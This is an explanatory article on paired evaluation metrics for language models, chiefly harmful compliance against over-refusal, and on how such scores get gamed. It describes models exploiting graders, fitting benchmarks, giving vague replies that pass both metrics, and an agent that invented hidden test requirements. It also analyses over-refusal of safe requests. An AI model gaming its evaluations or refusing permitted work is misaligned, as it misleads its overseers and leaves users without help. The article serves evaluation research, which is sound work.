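# Paired Metrics in Language Model Evaluation and Whether They Resist Gaming

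## What is a counterbalanced metric pair, and what counts as gaming one?

Developers publish test scores, including some for safety, when they release a large language model. A typical safety test sends the model a few hundred dangerous requests and counts how often it gives unsafe help, which researchers call harmful compliance. A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score, but it is useless because it also refuses to fix a spreadsheet or explain a tax form.

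Two measures form a counterbalanced metric pair when the easiest way to improve one worsens the other. For example, a model can avoid harmful compliance by refusing every request, so evaluators usually also measure over-refusal, which is how often the model turns down a request it could have answered safely. Refusing everything gives the worst possible over-refusal score. It is a degenerate policy, meaning a trivial behaviour that scores perfectly on one measure. Answering everything is the opposite degenerate policy, since a model that never refuses cannot over-refuse.

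### Grove and Goodhart

The idea of pairing metrics comes from factory management. *High Output Management* (Grove, 1983), a book based on running the chip maker Intel, warns that managers steer towards whatever they measure, as cyclists steer towards whatever they look at. A manager who starts tracking inventory will drive it down, which helps until stock is so low that a change in demand causes shortages. Grove therefore advises pairing indicators "so that together both effect and counter-effect are measured", in this case by tracking shortages as well as inventory. For software, the book pairs a unit's completion date with its capability, to discourage programmers from polishing a compiler forever or rushing out a bad one. For an accounts office, it pairs the number of vouchers processed with the number of errors that auditors or suppliers find.

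Grove was worried about overreaction. In the inventory example, the manager is honest and the stock count is accurate, so the only danger is that the manager takes a good change too far. Grove expected that monitoring both metrics together would keep things "in the optimum middle ground", which is a weaker claim than saying that the pair resists gaming.

The standard reference for what happens when people push on a measure itself comes from monetary policy. Charles Goodhart advised the Bank of England in the early 1970s, when the Bank had found an apparently stable statistical relationship for the demand for money and used it to argue for lifting controls on lending. Within a couple of years the relationship broke down for broad money, the Bank's main gauge. Goodhart attributes much of this to banks competing for deposits, which raised deposit rates so far that some borrowers could arguably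 profit by depositing the money they borrowed. The relationship continued to hold for narrow money, which was not the Bank's main gauge. Other developed countries had similar trouble, and the worst breakdown was almost always in the measure the central bank preferred. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that he turned this observation into a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference, writing that a statistical regularity collapses when a government relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

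Nobody in that episode needed to falsify anything, and gaming a language model's score likewise requires no intent. Gaming means raising the score without improving the quality it is meant to measure, and an automated training process can do that as easily as people can.

### The frontier

To see what we can and cannot learn from a pair of evaluation scores, suppose a chatbot gives each request a risk score and refuses whenever the score exceeds a threshold. Risk scores for benign requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Those for harmful requests follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The distributions overlap because some benign requests look harmful and some harmful ones look benign.

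With the threshold at 1, the chatbot refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of benign ones. Lowering the threshold to 0 raises these figures to 98% and 50%. Someone who saw only the results for harmful requests would think the chatbot had become much safer, but it is no better at telling the two kinds apart. At a threshold of −1, it refuses 99.9% of harmful requests and 84% of benign ones. Both reductions in the threshold increase benign refusals by 34 percentage points, but the first increases refusals of harmful requests by 14 points and the second by only about 2.

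These settings all lie on the frontier, the curve of best available score pairs, where neither score can improve without the other getting worse. With these distributions, no rule based on the risk score alone beats a simple threshold. Going from 84/16 to 98/50 is a trade along the frontier. Suppose the developer improves the chatbot itself, so that harmful requests have an average risk score of 3 instead of 2, and sets the threshold at 1.5. The chatbot then refuses 93% of harmful requests and 7% of benign ones. This is a joint improvement, because both scores are better than at 84/16, and the whole frontier has moved.

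The arithmetic belongs to signal detection theory, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) credits to Green and colleagues' work of 1966. Write $H$ for the share of harmful requests refused, $F$ for the share of benign requests refused, and $z$ for the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

$d'$ is the distance between the two bell curves, so it measures discrimination. The criterion $c$ is the threshold's position relative to their midpoint, and a lower $c$ means the model refuses more readily. The 84/16 and 98/50 settings both have a $d'$ of 2, but $c$ is 0 at 84/16 and −1 at 98/50. At 93/7, $d'$ is 3 and $c$ is 0.

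This helps with cases that look like a simple trade-off. If the improved chatbot had its threshold at 0.5, it would refuse 99% of harmful requests and 31% of benign ones. Compared with 84/16, the second score is worse. But $d'$, which takes both rates to calculate, is still 3. The developer built a better discriminator, then set the threshold so cautiously that benign refusals rose despite the improvement.

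Real chatbots may not contain a risk score, but their refusals can still be analysed in these terms. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 13 models with different system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. All 13 were readier to refuse under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering; average $c$ was 0.30 with the first kind and 0.55 with the second. At the study's average $d'$ of about 2.4, a model given the first kind would refuse roughly 81% of harmful requests instead of 74%, and 7% of benign ones instead of 4%. More explicit instructions also lowered $c$, from 0.51 to 0.36, with no reliable effect on $d'$. Discrimination depended far more on the model than on the system prompt, so rewriting the prompt mostly moves a model along the frontier.

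Gupta and Tanwisuth assume equal spreads for the two distributions, never sweep a real threshold, and test the three proprietary models on only 28 to 30 requests each. So the contrast between a consistent effect on $c$ and an inconsistent one on $d'$ is probably more reliable than any single value.

Evaluators also draw frontiers across models, keeping each model that no other beats on both scores. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) does this for 21 models. One of them, Meta's Llama-3-8B from 2024, had 0.30% harmful compliance and 11.12% over-refusal. Across all 21, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03), which the threshold model can explain. Differences in threshold push the two rates in opposite directions, while differences in discrimination push them in the same direction, so a mixed group of models can show no correlation. A comparison between models cannot refute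 the counterbalance, because the counterbalance concerns the easiest change to a single model.

### Other pairs

The same construction turns up wherever a measure has a lazy way to a perfect score.

| Measure on its own | Degenerate policy with a perfect score | Second measure that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | Refuse every request | Over-refusal |
| Wrong answers to factual questions | Reply "I don't know" every time | Correct answers |
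| Honesty, as the absence of false statements | Reply evasively and assert nothing | Helpfulness |
| Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often answers are right | Pick at random among four options and state 25% confidence | Accuracy |
| Resistance to injected instructions (commands planted in text that the model reads) | Ignore every document and do nothing | Task completion |

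In some pairs, a simple strategy can achieve a perfect score on one metric but not the other. A model that abstains from every factual question gives no wrong answers. Guessing at every question doesn't make every answer correct, but it never lowers the number of correct answers, so a developer who reports only that number has an incentive to encourage guessing.

### Four things that people call gaming

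People apply the word to at least four practices, and a second measure does not deal with them equally well.

One way to game a pair is to trade one metric against the other along the frontier and report only the one that improved. The trade itself is legitimate. When the chatbot refuses 98% of harmful requests and 50% of harmless ones, it does stop more harmful requests than at 84% and 16%, so the harm score is true. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common each kind of request is, multiplied by how serious a mistake on it is. In the worked example, the best threshold is 1 if the two products are equal and 0 if the product for harmful requests is about 7.4 times as large. A developer who publishes both numbers lets readers apply their own weights. It becomes gaming when the developer leaves out the 50% and readers take the 98% to mean that the chatbot is better at telling harmful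 requests from harmless ones.

A developer can also report selectively while publishing both numbers. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for the company's Llama 4 models were "fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. Doing this with a metric pair would produce a combination of scores that no single model achieves. If the original chatbot is run with its threshold at 0 for the harm test and at 2 for the over-refusal test, the published pair is 98% and 2%, which implies a $d'$ of 4 for a system whose true value is 2. Publishing both scores therefore clears a developer of selective reporting only if both come from the same model with the same settings.

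Fitting the test items is a different problem, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) separates two versions of it: "benchleaking", in which a benchmark's own test examples get into the training data, and "benchmaxxing", in which developers optimise towards a benchmark without seeing its test set. The paper cites recent audits in which an AI agent stated, in 23% of its attempts, hidden test requirements that nobody had given it, and kept following them after the auditors changed the task to contradict them. Its predecessor had never done so. Fitting can also happen without a leak. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that repeated evaluation and tuning let information about a benchmark influence development decisions. Counterbalancing gives little protection against this kind of fitting, because a model that has memorised which alarming-looking requests are harmless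 can refuse exactly the right ones. Both scores then rise, as they would if the model had really improved. Held-out questions, which evaluators keep from developers, are the natural check.

Another kind of gaming exploits the grader, which is the person, rule or language model that labels each response, or the formula that turns labels into a score. Early graders could detect refusals by looking for stock openings such as "I can't". *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) notes that Qwen 3, an open-weight model, begins its reasoning with "Okay," whether or not it is about to refuse. A grader that matched openings would miss those refusals, so measured over-refusal would fall even though users got the same treatment. Language-model graders have other weaknesses, such as favoring long answers, and a model trained on a grader's feedback may learn to exploit the weakness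 instead of learning the skill. A formula that merges two scores into one can also be exploited. A second measure helps least when it shares the first one's flaw. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, grants that measures in tension make gaming harder, but adds that testing students in more subjects does nothing about students who cheat on tests.

The remaining practice is to fail in a way that neither metric measures. Metrics for harmful compliance and over-refusal both miss responses that accept a request but contain nothing useful. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces* describes such responses as extremely common in small models and nearly impossible to judge, even for human labellers. They do no harm when the request is dangerous, and they don't count as refusals when it is benign. A model that answered every message with a vague, agreeable paragraph could therefore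 get perfect scores on both metrics, which makes vagueness a degenerate policy for the pair.

Replies that do not refuse can vary widely in how often they are harmful. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports an experiment on a model without chat training, in which the researchers supplied the first words of each reply and graded refusal and harm separately. Among replies to unsafe prompts that did not refuse, the grader labelled 62% harmful with no supplied opening, 89% when the reply began with "How", and 1% when it began with one version of "Okay", set off by a blank line. Some of the other 99% may have been sensible, safe help and some may have been waffle, but neither label distinguishes the two. Clarifying questions raise the same difficulty. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that prompts encouraging them raised their share of all responses from 32% to 47%,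 and observed that standard evaluations often count such questions as refusals. If a grader counted them as answers, a model could lower its over-refusal rate by asking users what they meant without ever helping them.

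## When should a second metric prevent gaming?

Much of the theory comes from economists who study pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom use a model to work out when the opponents are right.

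In the simplest version, a worker splits effort between two tasks. The employer values both but can measure only task 1, with some noise, and pays a fixed wage plus a rate $\alpha$ for each unit of measured output. The rate that leaves the two of them best off together is

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task, $r$ is the worker's dislike of risk, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the measure. The $C$ terms are second derivatives of the worker's cost of effort. $C_{12}$ is positive when work on one task makes work on the other more costly. A high rate for task 1 then pulls effort away from task 2, so the employer should pay a lower rate, especially if task 2 is very valuable. If $C_{12}$ is negative, rewarding task 1 also increases effort on task 2.

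In the extreme case, where both tasks draw on the same hours and the unmeasured one is essential, the best bonus rate for the measured task is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. The bonus would come at the expense of care and helpful advice, which a homeowner can't easily measure. Commercial clients, who can specify and monitor quality, often do reward punctuality. A flat fee gets the work done only under the model's assumption that people willingly do some work without a bonus.

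Similar reasoning applies when a developer decides how hard to optimise a language model on a score. If a valuable quality is not being measured, the developer should either optimise less hard on the measures that compete with it or find a way to measure it too. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that manufacturers who pay by the piece often monitor quality carefully, which makes quantity and quality a counterbalanced metric pair.

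### Shortcuts and real improvement

The teachers and builders in these examples neglect part of the job but do not cheat. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), Kleinberg and Raghavan consider students who can also take shortcuts. Their grade depends on a test and homework. Studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the test mark, and looking up answers online raises only the homework mark.

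Suppose an hour of studying adds 3 points to both marks, an hour of cheating adds 5 points to the test mark alone, and an hour of looking up answers adds 5 points to the other mark alone. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade more than studying does. If the marks count equally, an hour of studying adds 3 points to the grade and an hour of either shortcut adds only 2.5. Studying adds the most only if the teacher keeps the test's weight between 40% and 60% of the grade. Above 60%, cheating adds more, and below 40%, looking up answers does.

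If the shortcuts instead add 7 points an hour, a student who spends half an hour on each gains 3.5 points on both marks, which is more than an hour of studying adds to either. No weighting of the two marks can then make studying the better choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, a grading rule can produce the effort the teacher wants exactly when students cannot improve their marks by replacing that effort with something else. If any rule that rewards higher marks can do this, a weighted sum can too.

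Their model assumes that no action lowers a score. In a counterbalanced metric pair, a shortcut that raises one score lowers the other, which makes the pair much harder to game. Suppose that refusing more readily adds 5 points to a model's harm score and takes 4 off its over-refusal score, and that answering more readily does the reverse. Suppose also that the same effort spent on real improvement adds 3 points to each. Real improvement then raises the weighted total the most for any weight on the harm score between 22% and 78%, compared with 40% to 60% in the student example.

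The arithmetic also shows that a pair of metrics fails against any shortcut that raises both scores, such as memorising the test items or giving vague, agreeable replies. If the shortcut adds more to both scores than the same effort spent on real improvement, reweighting the scores does not help.

*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) proves that agents put all their effort into a single feature when each additional unit of effort is as hard as the last, but spread it across features when additional effort gets harder. A developer with one very easy way to raise a score may therefore put most of its effort into that.

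### What happens to a third quality

The refusal pair leaves out many qualities, including depth of help. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a machine that maximises a score covering only some of the attributes a person cares about. Its example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and because attention is limited, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100.

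The best possible feed has 5 units of each of the four attributes, a total of 20. A machine that maximises only revenue and engagement quality ends up with 7.1 units of each and none of the other two, a total of 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's calculations, maximising any pair of attributes eventually left the person worse off than at the start.

Their main theorem says that the loss can be as large as you like, but it needs several assumptions:

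- All the attributes draw on a shared, fixed resource, so that pushing one up far enough must push another down.
- Extreme trade-offs are bad ones. Formally, the set of feasible states above any given level of utility is compact, which roughly means that going too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall very low.
- The machine keeps optimising the same score to its limit.

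These assumptions fit language models only in part. The loss from neglecting depth is limited because a useless answer is about as shallow as an answer can get, although confident wrong advice can be worse than no answer. The resource isn't fixed either, since a more capable model may improve on every quality at once. The mechanism is still a good reason to expect neglect, even where unlimited loss is implausible.

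Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe a way to avoid this problem using only two attributes at a time. At each step, the person picks the attribute where a unit of resource adds the most utility and the one where it adds the least. The machine then optimises those two and holds all the others constant. Repeating this leads to the best possible state. The main difficulty is holding constant many attributes that nobody has specified.

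Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI. In their version, an AI system has limited effort and responds partly to its evaluation score and partly to what its developer values. They prove that the system puts less effort than it should into qualities the evaluation doesn't cover.

We can use their formula to see what adding a second measure does. Suppose three qualities are equally valuable: refusing harmful requests, answering benign ones, and depth. Suppose also that each quality equals the square root of its share of the effort, and that the score and the developer's real values carry equal weight.

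| What the evaluation rewards | Harmful refusals | Benign answers | Depth | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful refusals only | 67% of effort | 17% | 17% | 1.63 |
| Both, each at the full reward | 44% | 44% | 11% | 1.67 |
| Both, each at half the reward | 41% | 41% | 18% | 1.71 |
| Ideal split | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.73 |

The second measure raises the total, so the pair is worth having. But at full reward it takes effort from depth, because two rewarded qualities now compete with depth instead of one. Halving the rewards increases both the total and the effort spent on depth, in line with Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice. The example also contradicts Wang and Huang's corollary that a measured quality gets too little effort whenever its reward is below its true value. At half reward, each measured quality gets 41% of the effort, above the ideal 33%, because effort depends on rewards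 relative to one another.

The gap could widen for agents that use tools. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds at least one quality to check, and that a fixed share of tool pairs adds another. If every pair did, two metrics would cover two of 55 qualities for an agent with 10 tools, and two of 210 for an agent with 20.

### How the merging formula sets the incentive

Leaderboards usually need one number, and the formula that merges two scores determines how much gain in one offsets a loss in the other. Suppose evaluators record the percentage of harmful requests a model refuses and the percentage of benign requests it answers. Model A refuses everything and scores (100, 0), model B scores (80, 80), and model C scores (99, 62).

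| Formula | Refuse-all | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 50 | 80 | 80.5 | C |
| Root mean square | 70.7 | 80 | 82.6 | C |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 80 | 76.2 | B |
| Distance to optimum | 29.3 | 80 | 73.1 | B |
| Lower of the two scores | 0 | 80 | 62 | B |
| Pooled accuracy, 80% of test items harmful | 80 | 80 | 91.6 | C |

The average weights the two scores equally, so C's 19-point lead on harmful requests outweighs its 18-point deficit on benign ones. The harmonic mean, $2xy/(x+y)$, is zero if either score is zero. The root mean square is the worst of the symmetric formulas here because it rewards unequal scores, ranking refuse-all above a model that scores 70 on both.

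The distance score comes from Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, a ranking that combines safety with capability. With both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, it is

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{(1-x)^2 + (1-y)^2}{2}}$$

which measures how close a model comes to a perfect result on both. Li and colleagues rejected the average because it pays as much for raising one score and ignoring the other as for improving both.

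For model C, one more point on benign requests raises the distance score by about 0.7, while one more point on harmful requests raises it by about 0.01. This weighting suits a developer who worries about over-refusal much better than one who worries about rare catastrophes, because going from 99% to 100% of harmful requests refused barely changes the score.

*Libra-Leaderboard* also shows why the choice of second metric matters. A model that refused everything would fail the capability tests, but one that refused only requests that look alarming might pass. The leaderboard tests for overreaction to harmless prompts as part of the safety score, which Li and colleagues calculate by averaging results over 57 datasets. The safety score therefore still uses the plain average that they rejected for the final score.

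The mix of test items implicitly determines how much each type of error affects pooled accuracy. When 80% of the items are harmful, refuse-all ties with B, and at 90% it beats B by 10 points. Evaluators who pool items need to report the mix or, better, the two rates.

The choice of formula can matter less for a single model than it appears to from the table. For the risk-scoring chatbot in the earlier example, the average, the harmonic mean, the root mean square and the distance score all peak at a threshold of 1. The formulas give different results when evaluators compare models at different points, or when one score is much easier to improve than the other.

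Training can also use formulas that merge metrics. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) gives each reply a pass or fail for format, length and diversity, then takes the lowest of the three as the reward. A reply that fails any check gets zero, so passing the others can't make up for it. But a correctly formatted, novel reply of the right length can still be dull. Other pairs need different formulas, such as penalties for wrong answers, or proper scoring rules, which reward honest statements of confidence.

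### Setting a minimum for one measure

Instead of merging two scores, an evaluator can require a minimum on one and rank the qualifying models by the other. This makes the value judgement visible as a single number, the minimum. If models must refuse at least 95% of harmful requests, B is disqualified and C wins with 62, while refuse-all qualifies but comes last with 0. If the minimum is 80%, B wins.

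A minimum also makes trades along the frontier harder to present as progress. The chatbot above must set its threshold at about 0.36 to refuse 95% of harmful requests, and it then refuses 36% of benign ones. If its developer improves it so that harmful requests score 3 on average, the threshold can rise to 1.36 and benign refusals drop to 9%. Once a model is at the minimum, only better discrimination or some other kind of gaming can raise the other score.

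The drawback is that developers get no reward for exceeding the minimum. In Manheim's aviation example, airlines treated a legal limit on flight crews' hours as a target and scheduled up to it, which may have left crews more overworked than before.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) applied the same idea to training. It used separate models for reward and cost, and adjusted the weight on cost as training went on. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested a related method by training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking or informing. An average of several other text metrics stood in for human judgement.

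When Moskovitz and colleagues maximised either reward alone, the stand-in for human judgement rose and then fell. They therefore set a target for each reward near the turning point, and trained the model to stay close to its original behaviour while meeting both targets. The training objective was

$$\max_\pi \min_{\mu \ge 0}\; v_0 + \sum_i \mu_i\,(v_i - \theta_i)$$

where $\pi$ is the model's behaviour, $v_0$ is closeness to the original model, $v_i$ is the average value of reward $i$ and $\theta_i$ is its target. Each weight $\mu_i$ grows while its reward is below target and shrinks once the reward exceeds it, so nobody has to fix the weights in advance.

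This beat ordinary training with the best fixed weights from ten trial runs. Exact targets did slightly better than minimums, perhaps because the intent reward rose past the point where it was useful when it had only a minimum. Targets 10% too high or too low both gave worse results. The best targets also changed when the researchers considered the two rewards together, because the rewards were correlated. So a maximum can matter as much as a minimum, and to find either, a developer must at least occasionally check the quality that the rewards stand for independently of the rewards.

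*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) re-implemented the method with a reward model based on a language model. Moskovitz and colleagues had noted that their kind of training guarantees good behaviour only for the average over all training steps, so the guarantee may not hold for the final model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this problem for training with minimum standards.

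### Secrecy, randomisation and late choices

Manheim's other defences address kinds of gaming that pairing leaves open. Secrecy, usually in the form of held-out questions, works against fitting the test because developers know the goal but not the items. Manheim warns that secrecy becomes less effective as people see results and infer what produced them. Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt secrecy for the same reason, and add that it favours insiders.

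Diversification helps with the third quality. Manheim points out that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science and art count for nothing, so even a crude measure of them can be worth adding. For a refusal pair, evaluators might add a rough rating of how useful the answers are. But each new measure has its own weaknesses, which evaluators have to look for.

Randomisation can make gaming less rewarding, depending on what the evaluator randomises. Randomising the weights in a plain average achieves little, because a developer who cares about the expected score can plan for the average weights. Choosing extra tests at random from a long list works better, because every quality on the list then counts towards the expected score. Manheim's main reservations are that random incentives fit the real goal less well and can seem unfair.

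Evaluators can also decide part of the metric after seeing the results, for example by discarding a test that a developer has evidently gamed. The risk of losing credit deters gaming, but feedback comes later and the evaluator could abuse this discretion. With the scores above, a developer free to choose the formula afterwards could rank either B or C first. Manheim suggests giving the decision to someone not directly involved.

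## How are harmful compliance and over-refusal measured together?

To measure the two refusal rates, evaluators write one set of requests that a model should refuse and another that it should answer, then decide which replies count as refusals. These choices can change both scores substantially even when the model stays the same.

### XSTest

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that use the vocabulary of unsafe ones, 25 for each of ten types. It also contains 200 unsafe counterparts, each written by making the smallest edit that turned a safe prompt into a clearly unsafe one. For example, a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program) becomes one about how to kill a person. The unsafe set exposes models that answer everything, and because the two sets share vocabulary, a model can't do well on both by reacting to the word "kill".

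Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts, partly refused another 22%, and did not fully comply with any of the unsafe ones. A small Mistral model without safety instructions fully refused less than 1% of the safe prompts and fully complied with 64% of the unsafe ones.

By 2024, XSTest had become too easy, and Llama-3-70B could answer nearly all of its safe prompts. Röttger and colleagues had warned that the test can reveal weaknesses but that passing it proves little, because every prompt is a single English sentence.

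### OR-Bench, step by step

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *OR-Bench*, automated the writing to get a larger and harder test.

1. Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful "seed" requests in each of ten categories, such as privacy, violence and self-harm.
2. The same model rewrote each seed as five borderline requests, meant to be safe but to alarm other models. The instructions ruled out fictional settings and reassuring words such as "legal", which it had overused in early attempts. In one rewrite, a question about breaking into a house became a plea from someone who had lost their keys.
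3. GPT-4-turbo, Llama-3-70B and Gemini-1.5-pro voted on whether each rewritten request was safe, and the majority decided. If the vote went against a request, a small model without safety moderation answered it, and the request still got in if the panel judged the answer safe.
4. The accepted requests became the main set of 80,000. The rejected ones supplied a harmful set of about 600.
5. Cui and colleagues then drew a hard set of about 1,000 from the accepted requests that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused.

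The second chance in step 3 is a weak point. A small model might answer a harmful request safely only because it doesn't know enough to give a dangerous answer.

### How many of the "safe" requests are harmful?

A mislabelled request damages the pair, because a model that rightly refuses it gets a worse over-refusal score. Cui and colleagues tested the panel on 100 requests. It accepted 96% of the safe ones and, wrongly, 16% of the harmful ones. They then assumed that 10% of the rewritten requests were harmful. Out of 1,000 requests, the panel would accept 900 × 0.96 = 864 safe ones and 100 × 0.16 = 16 harmful ones, so the harmful share of the accepted requests would be

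$$\frac{16}{864 + 16} \approx 1.8\%.$$

The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. The percentages imply that the test contained only 25 harmful requests, of which four got through. With a sample that small, the true error rate could plausibly be from 6% to 35%, which would put the harmful share between 0.7% and 3.9%. Cui and colleagues say that fewer than 10% of the rewritten requests were harmful, but 25% of the test sample was. With the test sample's mix, the harmful share would be 4 out of 76, or 5.3%. The panel was also tested partly against its own judgment, since the "correct" label was the majority of five votes and the panel cast one of them.

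Even 1.8% of 80,000 is about 1,450 requests, more than twice the size of the harmful set.

The hard set probably has a larger share of harmful requests than the main set, because models refuse harmful requests more often than safe ones and the hard set keeps the requests they refuse. If 1.8% of the main set were harmful, and 90% of the harmful requests and 5% of the safe ones were each refused by at least three of the selecting models, harmful requests would make up about 25% of the hard set.

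People who have checked the hard set disagree widely about how many of its requests are safe. Cui and colleagues had two experts label all 1,319 requests, and at least one expert flagged 2.9% of them. On review, they considered most of the flagged requests safe and only about 0.7% of the full set debatable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ORFuzz*, asked 20 volunteers about a random tenth of the set, and the majority called roughly half of those requests toxic. On average, 53% of volunteers called a hard-set request toxic, compared with 17% for a safe prompt from XSTest.

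Part of the gap arises because the volunteers judged whether a request was toxic, not whether a model could answer it safely. For example, nearly all of them called a request toxic when it asked how to express controversial opinions online while avoiding detection. That request has harmless answers, such as using a pseudonym, so refusing it would still be over-refusal. The volunteers' figure is therefore probably too high for this purpose. But they split almost evenly on about a third of the sampled requests, so a small difference between two models on the hard set may only mean that the models treat disputed requests differently.

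### A hard set depends on who found it hard

Cui and colleagues built the hard set from prompts that a group of models had refused, including Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini-1.5-pro. These models are bound to do badly on a set made partly from their own refusals. Llama-2-70B refused slightly less of the main set than the smaller Llama-2-7B did (13.9% against 16.5%), but more of the hard set (96.0% against 87.4%). Cui and colleagues suggest that the way the prompts were selected may explain this reversal, and they warn that the hard set exaggerates refusal rates compared with normal use.

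The hard set also becomes outdated, because it contains requests that models over-refused in 2024, and a newer model may over-refuse different ones. Zhang and colleagues found that even models of similar age had little overlap in which requests they over-refused. Of the requests sampled from XSTest's safe half and the hard set, none caused over-refusal in all five models tested, and only nine did so in three or more.

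### What the grader decides

Searching replies for stock phrases, the cheapest way to grade, can both mislabel answers as refusals and miss real refusals. Röttger and colleagues found that this method misclassified GPT-4's answer about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because the answer began by saying sorry about the hamster. For the Mistral model without safety instructions, phrase matching found refusals on 7.5% of the unsafe prompts, while human readers found full refusals on 23.5% and partial refusals on another 12.5%.

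Cui and colleagues compared the refusal rates given by a longer list of phrases with those given by GPT-4 as the grader. The phrase list gave a lower rate for all six models, by between 0.2 and 5.5 percentage points. Phrase matching may be good enough for a rough count of refusals, but it is no use for judging harm, because a reply can avoid every refusal phrase and still be harmless. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) scored graders from 0 to 1 on whether they rated harmful replies above harmless ones, and two phrase-matching methods scored 0.000 and 0.005.

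Studies differ in the labels they give a model grader. For OR-Bench, Cui and colleagues use two labels, refused and answered, and count any attempt at an answer as answered, however inaccurate or irrelevant. A reply that engages with a harmful request only to correct its premise therefore counts against the model. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, the May 2026 audit of open-weight models, uses three labels: refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. Both studies tested some of the same models on OR-Bench's harmful set.

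| Model | Answered, with two labels | Unsafe compliance, with three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.0% | 0.30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0% | 0.46% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 15.0% | 4.30% |

The studies also used different grader models and ran the tests differently, so the third label may not explain the whole gap. Either way, figures from the two columns can't be compared with each other.

Some cases don't fit any set of labels. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, a separate safety filter blocked 2% of requests before the model could reply, and the grader refused to classify 0.5% of the replies.

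### Graders agree on refusals more than on harm

The May 2026 audit graded every model twice, once with Llama-3.3-70B and once with Qwen-2.5-32B. The two graders' over-refusal results correlated almost perfectly (r = 0.990), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.847. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect. Their harmful compliance results correlated much less (r = 0.356).

For example, on a set of prompts about hate speech, the graders put Llama-3.1-8B's over-refusal at 8.61% and 8.71%, but its harmful compliance at 0.11% and 1.12%. They disagreed mostly about replies with partial disclaimers, indirect help or a safety warning before the answer. The low correlation may also be partly due to the narrow range of scores. Most of the models had harmful compliance close to zero on most of the tests, and when scores are that close, small disagreements can change the models'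 ranking.

The audit doesn't establish which grader is more accurate. One author read 50 replies on which the graders had reportedly disagreed. The author agreed with the Llama grader on 47 and the Qwen grader on 41. Two graders that disagree can't both match the same human label, so these totals are possible only if the check used coarser labels or the sample included cases where the graders agreed.

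*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) found a milder version of the same pattern. Three additional graders agreed with the study's main graders on 94% to 95% of refusal labels for benign requests, and on 85% to 91% of compliance labels for harmful requests. The tested defence's harmful compliance rate stayed between 1.96% and 2.82% whichever grader labelled the replies.

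The choice of grader matters more when developers have also trained the model on that grader's feedback. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a search agent, a model that looks things up before answering, on feedback from GPT-OSS-20B. On a set of adversarial prompts, GPT-OSS-20B labelled 84% of the agent's replies harmful before this training and 1.9% after it. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 91% harmful before and 15.7% after. Both graders found a large improvement, but the eightfold gap after training suggests that the agent had partly learned what GPT-OSS-20B would accept.

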